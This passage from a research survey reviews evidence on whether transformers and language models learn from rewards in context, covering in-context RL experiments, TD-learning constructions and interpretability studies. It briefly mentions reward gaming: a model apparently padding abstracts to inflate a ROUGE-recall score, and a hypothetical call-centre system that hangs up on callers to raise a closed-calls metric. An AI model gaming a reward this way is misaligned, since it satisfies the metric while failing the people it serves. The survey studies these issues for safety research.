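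p(sⱼ) < C · (1 − δ)^(j − b)

for ranks above b, where C, b and δ depend on the settings of the generator. If δ is 0.2, for example, this limit shrinks by a factor of about 87 over 20 ranks.

A network trained on Garnet gets little practice with this difficulty. That could explain why it scored zero on Pendulum, where random pushes rarely bring the pendulum upright. Garnet's lack of terminal states is a less likely reason, because every Pendulum episode runs for 200 steps. But the comparison changed both features at once, so it can't separate their effects.

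Wang and colleagues conclude that the network trained on Garnet tasks excels only on those tasks. It transferred to some extent, scoring between 75.6 and 90.5 percent in three sizes of Dark Room. But it took more than 20,000 steps in each, longer than PPO, so it lost the speed that makes in-context learning attractive.

The same comparison shows that AnyMDP is not a fully neutral source of random tasks. Wang and colleagues plotted the structure of the standard test problems and found the pattern they had built into their generator, in which random play rarely reaches the valuable states. OmniRL may therefore have learned a procedure that suits tasks with this pattern, just as the 2016 networks learned to use the link between two slot machines.

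OmniRL's results on easier tasks fit this suspicion. Slot machines and Garnet tasks don't require many steps to reach rare states, and both ordinary algorithms beat OmniRL on them. Slot machines also have only one state, fewer than any of OmniRL's training tasks, so the unfamiliar size could explain its loss there instead. Testing OmniRL on tasks that resemble AnyMDP but have many good states could separate these explanations.

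### New observations and new actions

OmniRL never received a new kind of input, because the researchers translated every task into numbered states. In a harder test, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) trained their Generally Learning Agents on data from the Ant robot, then ran them on robots with different sensors, joints and physics.

They began by recording PPO as it learned to control the Ant. To turn this single environment into many tasks, they drew random matrices Sⱼ and Aⱼ for each new task j and transformed every observation s and action a:

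s′ = Sⱼ s, a′ = Aⱼ a

The transformed observations have 64 numbers and the actions have 16, whatever the robot. Because the mixture differs from task to task, the network can't store which input measures a knee angle or which output moves a leg. It has to infer this from the context.

The training also differed from ordinary algorithm distillation by skipping parts of each learning history. The network was given the behaviour of an early policy and had to predict the actions of the policy several PPO updates later. In a small grid world, larger skips made the network learn faster in context. At the extreme, when the researchers used only the best policy's actions, the network memorized the solution to that one task.

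After training on the transformed Ant data, the network improved with experience on three unfamiliar problems. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot, and in Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a cart. Kirsch reports that the network often learned from fewer steps than PPO but levelled off at much lower returns:

| Problem | Range of the network's average return | Roughly what PPO reached |
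|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −200 to −100 | 2,000 |
| Cartpole | 250 to 400 | 800 |
| Ant, with a new transformation | 0 to 600 | 1,500 |

These figures are approximate, but the gaps are large. The network also fell well short on the Ant itself, so the change of robot can't be the only cause of the gaps. Kirsch expects more varied training tasks, larger models and longer contexts to help. In a 2023 talk, Kirsch called the transfer to other robots "early results".

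The gain on HalfCheetah is weak evidence of learning for another reason. The reward there is forward speed minus a penalty for forceful movements, so a robot that stood still would score about zero. The network could have risen from −200 towards −100 just by moving its joints less. Reacher has a similar penalty. PPO's actions often become less random as it learns, and a network might copy this trend from the Ant data without using its rewards.

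Replacing the rewards in the context with false ones would test whether the network uses them on the new robots. If returns still rose, the network would only be reproducing the general course of PPO's training. If they stopped rising, it must have been using the rewards to control, however poorly, a body it had never encountered.

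## Do language models learn from the rewards in their context?

The false-reward test is easy to run on a language model because researchers can edit the text in its context. They place the model's past attempts at a task in the prompt, each followed by a score, and ask it to try again. Most of the models tested had no special training for this. The prompt describes the task in words, so the model doesn't have to infer it from rewards, whereas the networks in Dark Room did. Researchers disagree about whether the rewards affect the next attempt much, or whether the model improves just from seeing its earlier attempts.

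### The evidence that rewards are enough

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that ordinary language models already carry out reinforcement learning in context. In their method, the model repeatedly attempts a task and receives a number labelled "Reward" after each attempt. Before each new attempt, it sees the task again with its earlier attempts and their rewards, plus a short instruction either to try something completely different or to use the earlier attempts to score higher. In one version the two instructions alternate, and in another the model chooses between them.

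In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 up to 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. It solved 90 percent with alternating instructions and 84 percent when it chose for itself. Picking the best of many independent attempts solved 49 percent. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes comments on its own attempts, solved 47 and 44 percent.

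The gains elsewhere were smaller. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 88 points out of 100 with the reward method, 83 with Self-Refine, and 75 with the best of many independent attempts. On AIME, a US mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3-32B improved from 23 to 47 percent with the reward method and reached 43 percent with Self-Refine. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, Self-Refine did slightly better.

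The Game of 24 and ScienceWorld scores count the best attempt so far, so they can rise just because the attempts vary. Song and colleagues checked this by asking the model for a different answer each time without showing it any rewards, and the best scores were much lower. Performance also fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts. They conclude that the process is probably reinforcement learning because it behaves as reinforcement learning would, an argument they call a "duck test".

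However, the Game of 24 is a poor test of learning from an environment, because GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24. The rewards contained no outside information, although they may have helped the model apply its own judgement more consistently. Setting them all to zero also marked good steps as failures instead of just removing the feedback, because zero in this game means that a step has made 24 impossible. Song and colleagues did not test flipped or random rewards.

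Their strongest evidence comes from a task whose answers the model could not already know. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. After 200 rounds, the model scored 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.46 for Reflexion.

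The rewards are the natural explanation for this gain, but the model may not have learned much about the papers. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so the model could score higher by writing longer abstracts with more words likely to match, a mild form of gaming the reward. Repeating the experiment with a length limit would show how much of the gain came from padding.

### Copying, retrieval and learning from reward

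A language model can also improve with experience without any reward, by copying itself. Seeing an attempt in the context makes the model more likely to produce a similar one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and a model picks the right one 60 percent of the time. If it reads ten of its own answers and repeats the more common one, breaking ties at random, it will be right about 73 percent of the time. On a question where it is right only 40 percent of the time, the same copying lowers its success rate to about 27 percent.

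Copying differs from task retrieval because the solution comes from the context, not from the weights. False rewards affect the two processes differently:

| Process | What the model takes from the context | Effect of false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying its own attempts | Words or actions to repeat | None |
| Task retrieval | Clues to which training task it faces | Harmful if the rewards are the clues |
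| Learning from reward | Which attempts to build on and which to avoid | Harmful |

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, observed Google's Gemma 2 models both copying actions and using rewards. They gave the models records of random play on a ten-armed slot machine, with the last action repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time, even if it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14 percent of the time and tended to choose the action with the highest reward so far.

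The larger model used its rewards but explored too little. On average, it tried only about 65 percent of the ten arms over 50 pulls, so it often never found the best one.

A longer history can make a model perform worse by leading it to copy its own earlier responses. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested Qwen3-8B in a maze. It scored 74 when it could see only its last six moves and 39 when it could see all of them, although the full history contains more information about the maze. They found that the model paid more attention to its own earlier responses as the history grew, and that this led it to repeat itself. The effect depends on the task and the model. GPT-4o mini also did worse in the maze with the full history, but it did better on household tasks and online shopping.

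### What happened when the rewards were false

Kwon and colleagues ran the test missing from Song and colleagues' experiments. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The reward for a program was the share of automatic tests it passed. Qwen-3.5-9B built up a history on 40 tasks from each set, making 10 attempts per task in ScienceWorld and 50 in programming. For programming, the prompt showed at most ten earlier attempts, drawn at random.

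They compared true rewards with three alternatives: flipped rewards, which gave the best attempts the lowest scores; random rewards, which had no connection to the attempts; and no rewards in the prompt. The model improved in every case. With true rewards, it clearly beat a model that saw no earlier attempts, and it did about as well with random or missing rewards as with true ones. Flipped rewards slightly reduced its scores on the programming problems, but it still scored well above the model that saw no earlier attempts.

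The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from true rewards. On HumanEval+, the final pass rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −5.6 to 13.0. On MBPP+, half of the tasks that improved did best with true rewards.

In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same five past attempts in every condition, so that only the rewards differed. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, which makes 360 pairs of a task and a model:

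- In 213 pairs, the attempts with true rewards did not improve the score.
- In 133, the score improved, but flipped or random rewards did at least as well as true ones.
- In 14, the score improved and true rewards did better than both flipped and random ones.

A pair belongs to the last group only if true rewards beat both alternatives, so this comparison counts ties against the rewards. Kwon and colleagues do not report the number of ties, but it was probably large. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would come first in about a third of the 147 improved pairs (49), but they came first in only 14. Ties are likely on programming problems because a model can pass every test under all three conditions. The 14 pairs therefore don't show how often rewards matter on problems where they could change the score.

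### How much rewards affect repetition

Kwon and colleagues also measured how likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to repeat a particular attempt. They placed ten programs in the context and calculated the effect of showing one of them, x, as

Δ = log p(x | context with x) − log p(x | context without x)

They averaged this over the program's tokens, the words and word pieces the model processes. A value of 0.416 means showing the program made each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. They then sampled new programs and counted how many had the same structure as the best or worst program in the context.

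| What the context contained | Δ, worst program | Δ, best program | Repeats of worst | Repeats of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programs | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Programs with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, but with this program's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change in reward moved the model in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, but Kwon and colleagues emphasize how small the effects were. The largest effect, compared with giving no rewards, was 0.058, about 14 percent of the effect of showing the model the worst program at all.

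Other comparisons in the same data make the rewards look more important. Switching the worst program's reward from true to flipped changed Δ by 0.114, or 27 percent of the effect of showing the program. The counts of repeated programs fit the copying explanation even less well. Showing the best program without a reward raised its repetition rate from 1.1 to 1.8 percent, and adding the true rewards raised it to 3.0 percent. The rewards therefore affected repetition of the best program more than showing it did, although both effects were small.

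A program's position in the context mattered more than its reward. Moving the best program to the end raised its repetition rate from 3.0 to 13.2 percent, and adding five extra copies raised it to 22.8 percent. However, moving the worst program to the end raised its rate only from 2.5 to 3.2 percent, so the model evidently did not copy whatever came last. It could distinguish good programs from bad ones, either by their rewards or by the code itself. This test can't show which it used, because the true rewards were always included.

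Reasoning also seems to have helped the model choose which programs to repeat. When it wrote a short thought before answering, it repeated the best program 5.7 percent of the time and the worst 1.3 percent. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0 and 2.5 percent.

Negative feedback did little to stop the model from copying. With true rewards, 30.5 percent of new programs matched one in the context, compared with 16.3 percent when the model saw no programs. Setting every reward to zero lowered the share to about 27 percent. Telling the model to try a meaningfully different direction left it at about 30 percent.

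### What the model takes from its old attempts

If the rewards contribute little, the attempts themselves must be useful in some way. Kwon and colleagues changed their content to find out how:

| What the context contained | MBPP+ score | ScienceWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts built up over earlier rounds | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Those attempts with their steps shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
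| Those attempts with a syntax error added | 0.242 | not tested |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Shuffled and broken attempts worked as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on an attempt's surface form rather than its meaning. But a shuffled program still contains the right function names and most of the right operations, and a capable model can ignore a syntax error. A shuffled list of actions in ScienceWorld still shows which objects and actions matter. The model may therefore have taken useful information about the task from the damaged attempts.

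Showing the model attempts at a different task clearly hurt its performance on the programming problems. In ScienceWorld, the model did almost exactly as well with such attempts as with its own accumulated history. Kwon and colleagues note that ScienceWorld tasks share many of the same states and actions, so an attempt at one may be informative about another.

These results suggest that programming is a poor test of whether models learn from reward. The problem description and the code contain most of what a model needs to judge an attempt, so the score adds little. By contrast, knowing that a player pulled arm 3 of a slot machine is useless without the payout.

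*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) replaced the names of categories with abstract labels that a model could not guess. A Llama model's accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions rose from 3.0 to 58.4 percent with the most successful method, but stayed at about 2 percent with the simplest. A model can thus learn a great deal from feedback when it has no other way to find the answer, but this depends heavily on the method.

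Kwon and colleagues also gave the model little room to reason about its rewards. In ScienceWorld, it had to reply with a single action and no explanation. Flipping the rewards did reduce its performance in ScienceWorld when they replaced the numerical rewards with words such as "failure" and "partial success". The weak effect of numerical rewards may therefore be partly due to their format.

Their study covers open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and some mid-sized commercial ones, including GPT-5 mini. None was specially trained to use rewards from context, and all saw raw attempts rather than summaries. Within those limits, the study shows that a rising curve is weak evidence of reinforcement learning. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' result for new abstracts, where the model had far less information apart from the rewards.

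### Training a model to use its earlier episodes

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* presents ORBIT, a multi-episode method that trains language models to use their experience. Qwen3 models were trained on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a version of Blackjack. The model played each game for three episodes, and hidden details such as the secret word or the position of the mines stayed the same throughout. As in RL², the training reward covered all of a task's episodes, and here it was the number of episodes the model won.

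The researchers tested the models on two games that were not in the training set. In Maze, the model has nine moves to reach the goal and sees only the four neighbouring squares. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a secret code. Success rates rose over the three episodes in both games, and the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the scaling tests, they reported the version of each model with the best third-episode score, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

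Better general play could explain part of the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained another 8-billion-parameter model on the same five games but rewarded it for single episodes. These are the success rates in the third episode:

| Model with 8 billion parameters | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% | 27% |
| Training on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

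Training on single episodes accounted for most of the gain in Maze but did not help in Mastermind. The single-episode model also stopped improving early or got worse from one episode to the next. Larger ORBIT models improved most in the third episode and little in the first, where the largest sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Better first attempts therefore can't fully explain the gains.

The researchers did not test ORBIT without its history, but the rules of Mastermind provide a substitute for that test. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possible codes. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place.

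If the first guess is wrong, this feedback divides the other codes into groups of 36, 27, 18, 18, 9, 6, 3 and 2. The second guess has at most nine possible results, and after each the player can name only one code. The last two guesses can therefore win for at most nine codes in any group. Adding these up gives

1 + (5 × 9) + 6 + 3 + 2 = 57

A player who remembers nothing from earlier episodes can therefore win at most 57 times in 120, or 47.5 percent, whatever the opening guess. ORBIT won 59 percent of the third episodes on 256 test games. That difference is too large to be luck, so ORBIT must have used what happened in the earlier episodes.

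It could have done this with a simple rule. Suppose a model repeats any code that has already won and otherwise starts afresh, with a 26 percent chance of winning the episode. Its success rate in the third episode is then 1 − 0.74³, or 59 percent. This is the return-to-the-reward rule from Dark Room. It is more than blind copying because it uses success as a signal, but it makes no use of failures. A player who made full use of six earlier guesses and their feedback would almost always know the code by the third episode.

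Some evidence suggests that ORBIT also responds to failure. In Maze, after losing the first episode, it visited 4.7 new squares on average in the second, compared with 1.6 for the untrained model. But the single-episode model visited 4.1, so most of this increase did not require training across episodes. A better test would be to count how often ORBIT wins the third episode after losing the first two.

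Mastermind is also fairly close to the training games. In Wordle, for example, the player also has to find a hidden sequence from feedback about correct symbols and positions. ORBIT's success shows that a model trained to use earlier episodes can do so in a new game, but not how different that game can be from the training games.

### Learning from failed attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used a similar training method that avoids the problem of repeated successes. They ended each series of attempts as soon as the model succeeded, so every second or third attempt followed a failure. They trained Qwen3-4B on series of up to three attempts and compared it with the same model given ordinary training on single attempts. Both versions had the same number of attempts in each training step.

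| Success within | Minesweeper, three-attempt training | Minesweeper, ordinary training | Online shopping, three-attempt training | Online shopping, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.1% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 73.4% |
| Two attempts | 66.4% | 54.9% | 84.4% | 74.6% |
| Three attempts | 74.4% | 55.1% | 89.1% | 75.2% |

The model with multi-attempt training did worse at first but much better by the last attempt, so a better first attempt can't explain its lead. It may still have gained simply by varying its play. In Minesweeper, it won the second attempt on about 40 percent of the boards where it had lost the first. A fresh attempt with no memory of the first might succeed nearly as often, since the model won 44 percent of its first attempts. But the boards it lost were probably harder than average, so the 40 percent may reflect some learning. Erasing the history before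 the second attempt would show how much.

The model also wrote a comment on each failed attempt, and a context with only these comments worked better than one with only the raw attempts. In Minesweeper, the success rate within three attempts was 80.5 percent with the comments and 69.5 percent with the raw attempts. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the rates were 56.4 and 34.8 percent. A comment can record what went wrong without giving the model a bad attempt to imitate, which fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that written summaries removed the extra copying that raw programs caused.

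### What Llama learned on Frozen Lake

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on FrozenLake, the grid game with holes that OmniRL also played. They collected games from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on 250 maps and trained Llama to predict the future reward of each move. They shuffled the episodes from each map, so unlike in algorithm distillation, the data contained no gradual improvement for the network to imitate.

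On 50 new maps of similar size, Llama reached the goal about 10 percent of the time at first and far more often later. Part of this rise came from the test itself, because the researchers replaced Llama's moves with random ones at the start and phased these out over the first 20 episodes. Under these conditions, any network that plays better than chance would reach the goal more often over time, even if it learned nothing.

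Two other tests provide better evidence. In one, the map changed without warning after 30 episodes, when the random moves had ended. Llama's success fell and then recovered almost to its previous level, so it must have adapted to the new map. In the other, Llama saw two paths that crossed, one leading to a hole and the other to the goal. It had to follow the first path and then switch to the second. Llama succeeded in all five trials, although copying either path from start to finish would have failed.

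It also improved on maps larger than those it had trained on, but by a smaller amount. Rentschler and Roberts call their findings "proof-of-concept" in the published version, and the experiment covers only one kind of game.

Exploration was Llama's main weakness. It usually avoided the holes but often walked in loops, and without forced random moves it settled into poor routes. Training on reward can make this problem worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on slot machine problems settled on an arm sooner than they had before training, sometimes on the wrong one, so within an episode they pulled the best arm either almost always or very rarely. Rentschler and Roberts suggest rewarding a move for what it contributes to later episodes, as ORBIT's training does.

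## Do trained networks contain a reinforcement learning rule?

A retriever and a learner can behave identically on familiar tasks, as they did on the five slot machines, but their internal computations should differ. A retriever needs something like a probability for each training task, while a learner needs estimates that it corrects as rewards arrive. Researchers have found signs of both, mostly in small networks.

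Saying that networks "contain" a reinforcement learning algorithm can mean that some set of weights would implement it, that training finds such weights, or that large networks use the algorithm. Proofs now show that such weights exist for several standard algorithms, and training has found them in some small experiments. There is much less evidence about large networks.

### Temporal difference learning

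Most of this work looks for temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard way to estimate the value V(s) of a state, which is the return an agent can expect from there. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The expression in square brackets is the TD error, and α is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. Suppose the agent values its current state at 2 and the next at 5, receives a reward of 1, and uses γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The error is therefore 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35.

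TD learning by itself only predicts rewards. Q-learning and a related algorithm, SARSA, apply the same kind of correction to the values of actions, and an agent can use those values to choose what to do.

### How a transformer layer can carry out the update

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) wrote down weights that make a transformer perform temporal difference (TD) learning on its context. They used linear attention, a simplified form of the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions in the input.

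Their input has one column for each recorded step, containing a list of numbers φ(s) that describes the state, the discounted description of the next state, and the reward. A last column describes the state whose value the network should estimate. The estimate is w·φ(s), where w starts at zero and changes from layer to layer:

w_new = w + (α/n) Σⱼ [ rⱼ + γ w·φ(s′ⱼ) − w·φ(sⱼ) ] φ(sⱼ)

This is the TD update averaged over the n steps in the context. The network keeps a TD error in the place in each column that held the reward, and never stores w explicitly. The reward equals the TD error while all value estimates are zero. Each layer compares the states in different columns, combines the errors of similar states, and replaces each error with the one that remains after the update. The same operation builds up the value estimate in the last column.

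For example, suppose an agent moved from A to B without reward, then from B to C for a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, let C have a value of 0, and let each layer correct the whole error (α/n = 1).

| | Error, A to B | Error, B to C | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first layer credits the reward to B, and the second carries it back to A. The weights contain nothing about A, B or C, so the same network could evaluate a different environment. Across 300 random tasks, a 15-layer version made smaller errors on average as its context grew.

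A network can also repeat the update without extra layers. According to *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a single linear layer can perform one TD update for each token it generates.

Other constructions go beyond prediction. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, gave transformer weights that implement SARSA and actor-critic learning, which updates a policy and a value estimate together. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, constructed a two-layer network that implements a smoothed version of Q-learning. The first layer weighs the possible next actions by their estimated values, and the second computes the update.

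These networks do only part of what an agent does. In Liang and Lai's design, the network takes the current value weights w as part of its input and returns improved weights, which ordinary code then uses to choose actions. For actor-critic learning, Liang and Lai also calculated part of the policy update in advance. When they supplied raw features instead, the trained network no longer recovered the exact update.

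### Does training find these weights?

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not produce them, because the same architecture can carry out other algorithms. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer linear transformer on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a simple test environment. All layers shared the same weights, with none fixed in advance. They trained the network only to predict values, yet on average over 30 runs its weights closely matched their construction, apart from scale.

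This did not happen when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same state descriptions. The tasks had to vary enough, as in the experiments on task diversity.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained a 30-layer network with Monte Carlo learning, which compares each prediction with the rewards that followed instead of with another estimate. The network still arrived at the TD weights. This suggests that the network trained with TD learning had not merely copied its training method.

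Liang and Lai trained a one-layer network to reproduce the updates of SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions. The network then closely tracked SARSA in 100 new environments. On a cliff-walking task unlike those in training, it matched SARSA to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path. This is good evidence that imitation can produce a general update rule, at least in a network whose input format suits the rule. Versions with a single head of softmax attention, the kind used in ordinary transformers, fell short of SARSA.

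They also proved that training converges to the right weights at an exponential rate if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. Mo and colleagues proved a similar local result for smoothed Q-learning. Training becomes harder as the target gets closer to always picking the best next action. In their analysis, halving the smoothing parameter multiplies the worst-case number of training steps by about 32.

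### What the emergence theorem proves

Wang, Chandra and Zhang asked why training on reward prediction leads to TD weights when nothing in the training target requires them. Their theorem concerns the loss

J(θ) = ‖ E[ δ ∇V_θ(s) ] ‖₁

Here θ is the network's weights, V_θ(s) is its prediction for state s, ∇ is the gradient, which measures how that prediction changes with each weight, and δ is the prediction's TD error. E averages over tasks and states, and the outer bars add up absolute values. J therefore measures how far an average training step would move the weights. The researchers proved that J approaches zero for the TD weights as the number of layers goes to infinity. Since J can't be negative, these weights minimize J globally in that limit. The same holds for Monte Carlo training.

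The proof applies to a transformer with linear attention, the same weights in every layer and many weights fixed at zero. The transformer's input lists every state once, with that state's reward and the exact average description of the next state, so the network doesn't have to use samples to estimate how the environment works.

The theorem doesn't show that training reaches a minimum of the loss, or that TD learning is the only minimizer. Any network whose predictions were exactly right would have an average error of zero, so it would also minimize J. If there were only a few training tasks, a network with room to store their values could achieve this by retrieval. The theorem holds for any mix of training tasks, so it can't explain why TD learning failed to appear when the tasks were too similar.

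The proof also establishes little about networks of practical depth. It multiplies an error that shrinks like γᴸ by a gradient that may grow like L², where L is the number of layers. With γ = 0.9 and constants ignored, this product is about 38 at 30 layers and 0.27 at 100. The evidence that the 30-layer network works is therefore mainly experimental.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to softmax attention. The proof requires each state to direct most of its attention to records of the same state, more than 95 percent when γ is 0.9. In small experiments, attention became more concentrated in this way during training, and the TD pattern appeared in the weights. Like the original theorem, this one covers only predicting values, not choosing actions.

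### A network that learned a different procedure

A network can adapt to new tasks without any of these textbook rules. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to predict optimal actions, much like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The tasks were 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes with a hidden reward. They described each square or junction with new random numbers in every task, so the network could not recognize a place from training.

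In new grids, the network came close to the best possible score after seeing a single reward. It took shortcuts, often through squares missing from its context, in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent by chance. Fang and Rajan then looked for the values that TD learning would produce. In the mazes, they could read out reliable values only within two or three steps of the reward, not far enough to guide the whole journey. The network did not seem to plan a route either, because it still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to the states in between.

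Their evidence suggests that in grids the network works out the position of each square and heads towards the goal. In the mazes, it marks the junctions on the path from the entrance to the reward and otherwise goes back towards the entrance. This works well because only 6 of the 127 places in the test maze require a left or right turn.

The network learns where the reward is and how the new observations relate to each other, so it isn't replaying a stored route. Its procedure resembles the return-to-the-reward rule with a map added. But the procedure depends on the geometry of the training tasks, so it would probably fail in an environment with a different structure.

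### Signs of TD learning in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors inside Llama 3 70B, a Meta model trained to predict text. They trained sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared these features with the quantities a Q-learning agent would compute.

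In one task, Llama chose left or right twice, and only the second choice earned a reward, so Llama had to take the later reward into account to make a good first choice. It often found the best policy. A Q-learning model described its choices slightly better than a model based only on immediate rewards, giving each actual choice about 2 or 3 percent more probability on average over several thousand choices.

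The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variation. Switching this feature off made Llama earn less reward and behave less like a Q-learning agent. Forcing it to a strongly negative value also weakened the match between later features and the agent's action values.

In another task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid. It predicted the same moves better with true rewards than with random ones, so it wasn't relying only on the sequence of moves. Switching off four features that had correlations of at least 0.75 with TD errors clearly reduced its accuracy, while switching off the least related features had little effect.

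These interventions make it unlikely that the correlations are a coincidence, but they don't rule out simpler explanations. The features might mainly track unexpected rewards, since errors based only on immediate reward also correlated highly with features in the grid task. The least related features are also a weak comparison, because some of them may do almost nothing in these tasks. Switching off equally active features that track immediate reward would be more informative.

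A third task provides some evidence that Llama's features track more than surprise. Llama saw a random walk through a network of 15 linked items, with no rewards, and had to predict the next item. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the TD error for predicting future visits, while the best match for ordinary surprise had a correlation of only 0.18. Switching off the TD feature lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent. This supports the idea that Llama makes longer-range predictions, but not that it learns from reward in particular.

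Even a clear TD error would not fully rule out retrieval, because a model that uses rewards to recognize a familiar kind of game would also perform worse without a signal about unexpected rewards. Demircan and colleagues have not traced how Llama computes the error or how the error changes a stored value, as it would in a learning rule. They also studied only one large model and trained separate autoencoders for each task.

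### Retrieval and learning in the same network

The clearest internal evidence for retrieval comes from sequence prediction without rewards or actions. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on rolls of loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains. For each training task k, they calculated a task vector θₖ, the network's average internal state on that task minus its average over all tasks. With a long enough context, the internal state h was roughly

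h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖ θₖ + ν

μ is the overall average, ν represents the current symbol, and the weights βₖ add up to one. These weights closely followed the posterior probabilities of the training tasks, as we would expect from a network that averages over its training tasks. With three tasks, the task vectors form a triangle. The state starts near the middle and moves towards one corner as the evidence accumulates.

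Yan and colleagues also replaced these weights with random ones. The network's predictions moved towards the mixture of tasks given by the new weights, so the network was using the weights.

They then trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90 percent of the data, and a varying number of rare tasks that shared the rest. With enough rare tasks, the networks could also handle new ones. On new tasks, their internal states moved almost entirely out of the plane of the triangle and into a separate set of directions. Yan and colleagues suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context the network lost:

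| Problem | Task vectors suppressed: common tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: common tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A loss above 100 percent means the network did worse than it would have without any context. Suppressing the task vectors mainly hurt performance on common tasks, while suppressing the other directions mainly hurt it on new ones. A single network can therefore retrieve familiar tasks and learn unfamiliar ones, using largely separate parts of its internal state. If networks trained on rewards work the same way, evidence that they retrieve training tasks would not rule out that they learn other tasks.

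The network's ability to handle new tasks depended on seeing little data for each rare task. When Yan and colleagues added tasks but kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the shift to learning did not occur within the range they could test. This strengthens the suspicion that less repetition explains part of the improvement in Wang, Shao and colleagues' experiment with AnyMDP.

Similar patterns appeared in 11 of 12 pretrained language models. On familiar word tasks, such as translating from English to French, the internal states approached the matching task vector as the prompt included more examples. On unnatural variants of these tasks, the states stayed mostly outside the space of the task vectors. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models, so it isn't clear whether the models rely on these states to make predictions.

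## How far can imitated optimization reach beyond its training tasks?

The difference between retrieval and learning matters for safety because it affects which solutions a network can find. A system that searches hard enough for a high score may find an extreme solution that nobody intended. For example, if a call centre scores its software by the number of calls it closes per hour, mild optimization leads to clearer menus and shorter scripts, but stronger optimization may lead the software to hang up on everyone. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general problem that, as a policy changes during training, it can move into situations where its evaluator is no longer reliable.

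Imitated optimization is goal-directed improvement that a network learned by copying an optimizing process. For example, such a network will hang up on callers only if the process it copied sometimes did, or if the network can search beyond the solutions it has seen.

### Faster than the source, but slightly worse in the end

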